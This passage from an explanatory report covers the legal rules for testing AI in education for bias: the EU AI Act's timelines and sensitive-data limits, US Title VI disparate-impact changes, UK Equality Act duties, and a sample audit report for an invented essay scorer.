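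| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | A ban on AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons |
| July 27, 2026 | The wider permission to use sensitive data in bias tests |
| December 2, 2027 | The high-risk duties for educational uses, originally due on August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

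According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 unless the developer substantially modifies it later or it is intended for public authorities. A private university could therefore keep using an essay scorer released in 2026 indefinitely, and if the scorer is unchanged, no one would have to test it under the Act.

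### Limits on sensitive data

European privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, among other things. Article 4a of the amended AI Act allows developers and schools to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The article does not require schools, or developers of systems that are not high-risk, to test for bias.

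The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits difficult. A school that relies on Article 4a may be unable to hand its records on religion to a hired auditor. The auditor could instead write the analysis code, have the school run it, and receive only the totals. Deletion also means that a school that wants to repeat the test after a model update may have to ask students about their religion again.

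Gender and family income are not specially protected categories, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them, and it is legally easier to test a system for bias against poor students than for bias against Muslims. In the United States, the federal student privacy law generally requires consent before a school shares identifiable records, though exceptions include some studies done for the school.

### Civil rights law in American schools

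Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include public schools and most universities. It does not mention religion or income. Other federal laws cover sex and disability.

Suppose a college rejects every applicant whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 0.5, and this excludes 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white ones. If the college chose the model to admit fewer Black students, that is intentional discrimination. If the college chose it because its predictions were accurate, the unequal result is a disparate impact, meaning a neutral rule harms one group more than another. Federal investigators traditionally asked whether such a gap was substantial, whether the rule met an important educational need, and whether another rule would meet that need with a smaller gap.

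The Supreme Court held in 1979 that intentional discrimination requires a decision-maker to act "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A college that keeps a model after an audit reveals a gap has therefore not necessarily discriminated intentionally, though the audit figures may help prove intent alongside other evidence. A school is more vulnerable to a legal challenge if its model uses race as an input, as Wisconsin's did, because the school is then explicitly treating students differently by race.

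Federal regulations under Title VI had covered discriminatory effects, or disparate impact, since 1964. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals could not sue over such effects, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered those agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Commerce Department did so in April 2026. The Education Department followed on July 24, 2026, with *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations*.

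The Education Department now investigates only claims of intentional discrimination. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) explain in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that state civil rights laws and Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, remain in force. They expect opponents to challenge the new rule in court. Schools have also received conflicting advice. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

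State AI laws do little to fill this gap for students. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That protects teachers applying for jobs, but not students whose essays are marked with AI. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included education, but in 2025 its legislature delayed the start until June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so schools there need to check which version applies.

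### Liability for unequal results without intent

The best argument for disparate-impact liability is that a ban on intentional discrimination misses most biased software. Scoring software can learn unfair marking from its training data without anyone intending it, and a developer that never tests for bias creates the least evidence against itself. Catherine Lhamon, a former head of civil rights at the Education Department, similarly says of schools in general that intent is harder to prove. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund adds in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) that the disparate-impact rules influenced school policies even when the government was not enforcing them, because districts knew that a later administration might.

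*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) makes the fullest case against rules that ban unintentional discrimination. The department argues that Congress banned only intentional discrimination in Title VI, so an agency may not ban more. It also argues that fear of liability pushes schools to balance their results by race, which means treating individuals differently because of their race and may violate the Constitution. It adds that schools must pay for statistical analyses even if they have done nothing wrong.

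The U.S. Department of Education claims that earlier administrations found schools guilty solely because data showed that they disciplined more minority students. Lhamon disputes this, saying that some investigations under President Obama found no unjustified impact. Still, the impossibility results support part of the department's concern. When base rates differ, a school liable for every gap could not safely use any imperfect model or rely on teachers' predictions.

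The argument about Title VI concerns who may create this liability, and Congress could settle it by changing the law. The argument about racial balancing depends on the remedy. The Justice Department fears that schools will set a lower admission threshold for one race. But a school can add missing attendance data, remove names or recalibrate everyone's scores without considering any student's race in its decisions. A narrower law could therefore hold a school liable only if it knew of such a remedy, could afford it and did not use it. The old question about alternatives was similar to this test, although a school that feared an investigation might have balanced its results anyway.

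### The United Kingdom

In Britain, institutions can still be liable for unintended discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the institution cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act applies to schools, universities and exam boards, and the protected characteristics include race, sex, disability, and religion or belief. If an AI scorer gives one ethnic group lower marks, a university could defend its use by showing that the marks reflect the skill the exam is meant to test.

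Public bodies must also consider equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. The case did not involve education, but it suggests a public university can't rely only on a company's assurance that its exam software is fair. Data protection law helps by specifically allowing organizations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality.

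Ofqual said in April 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because Ofqual's rules require human judgment. It also raised concerns about bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. The statement covers the qualifications Ofqual regulates, such as A-levels, but not homework or university essays.

### Poverty and research

Neither Title VI nor the Equality Act treats socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic. A school in Ohio or England could keep a model that makes twice as many errors about poor students as about rich ones, unless the errors also fall unequally on a protected group. One part of the Equality Act does require certain public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage in strategic decisions, but it gives students no right to sue. This part came into force in Scotland in 2018 and in Wales in 2021, and Labour promised in 2024 to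 extend it to England.

The EU may offer slightly more protection. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination based on social origin or property, so a developer's duty to look for biases that harm fundamental rights could cover income. How far this duty extends will depend on the standards and the courts.

Research has wider exemptions. The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This would cover a model built only to code interview transcripts. A general chatbot used for the same task does not fit the exemption, but the testing duties still would not apply, because coding interviews and reviewing papers are not on the high-risk list. A university that used AI reviews to decide whom to hire or promote could come under the separate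 rules on employment.

Research ethics boards don't fill this gap either. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. So if an LLM makes refugees appear less ambitious for their children than they are, the harm to refugees who never took part is largely outside the board's review. Even without a new law, journals and funders could require a human check of the codes for each group.

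### What an audit report must contain

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and know what will happen if the system fails. The example below is for an invented essay scorer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Name and version of the model, full prompt, settings, and test dates of November 2 to 6, 2026 |
| Task | Marks eighth graders' essays from 1 to 6; a teacher confirms each mark |
| Groups | English learners and other students, from school records; religion and income not tested |
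| Sample sizes | 250 essays by English learners and 900 by others, with human marks given without names |
| Measures | Machine mark minus human mark, compared between groups overall and among essays with the same human mark |
| Uncertainty | English learners marked 0.16 points too low relative to others; 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Threshold for action | A gap of 0.20 points, chosen before the test |
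| Date of retest | May 2027, or before any change to the model or prompt |

An audit report should list every measure the auditor tried, because a company could otherwise publish only the ones it passed. It should also name who paid, who chose the tests and which groups the audit left out, so that nobody mistakes an untested group for one the system treats fairly.

In this example, the estimated gap is below the limit but the confidence interval extends above it, so the scorer has neither passed nor failed. Hartmann and colleagues suggest declaring a violation only if the whole interval is above the limit, and it makes sense to clear a system only if the whole interval is below it. If the real gap is 0.16, showing that it is below 0.20 would take about 3,000 essays from each group. Few schools have that many, so the report also needs a rule for unclear results. For example, until the retest,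 the school could have teachers mark every essay before they see the machine's mark.
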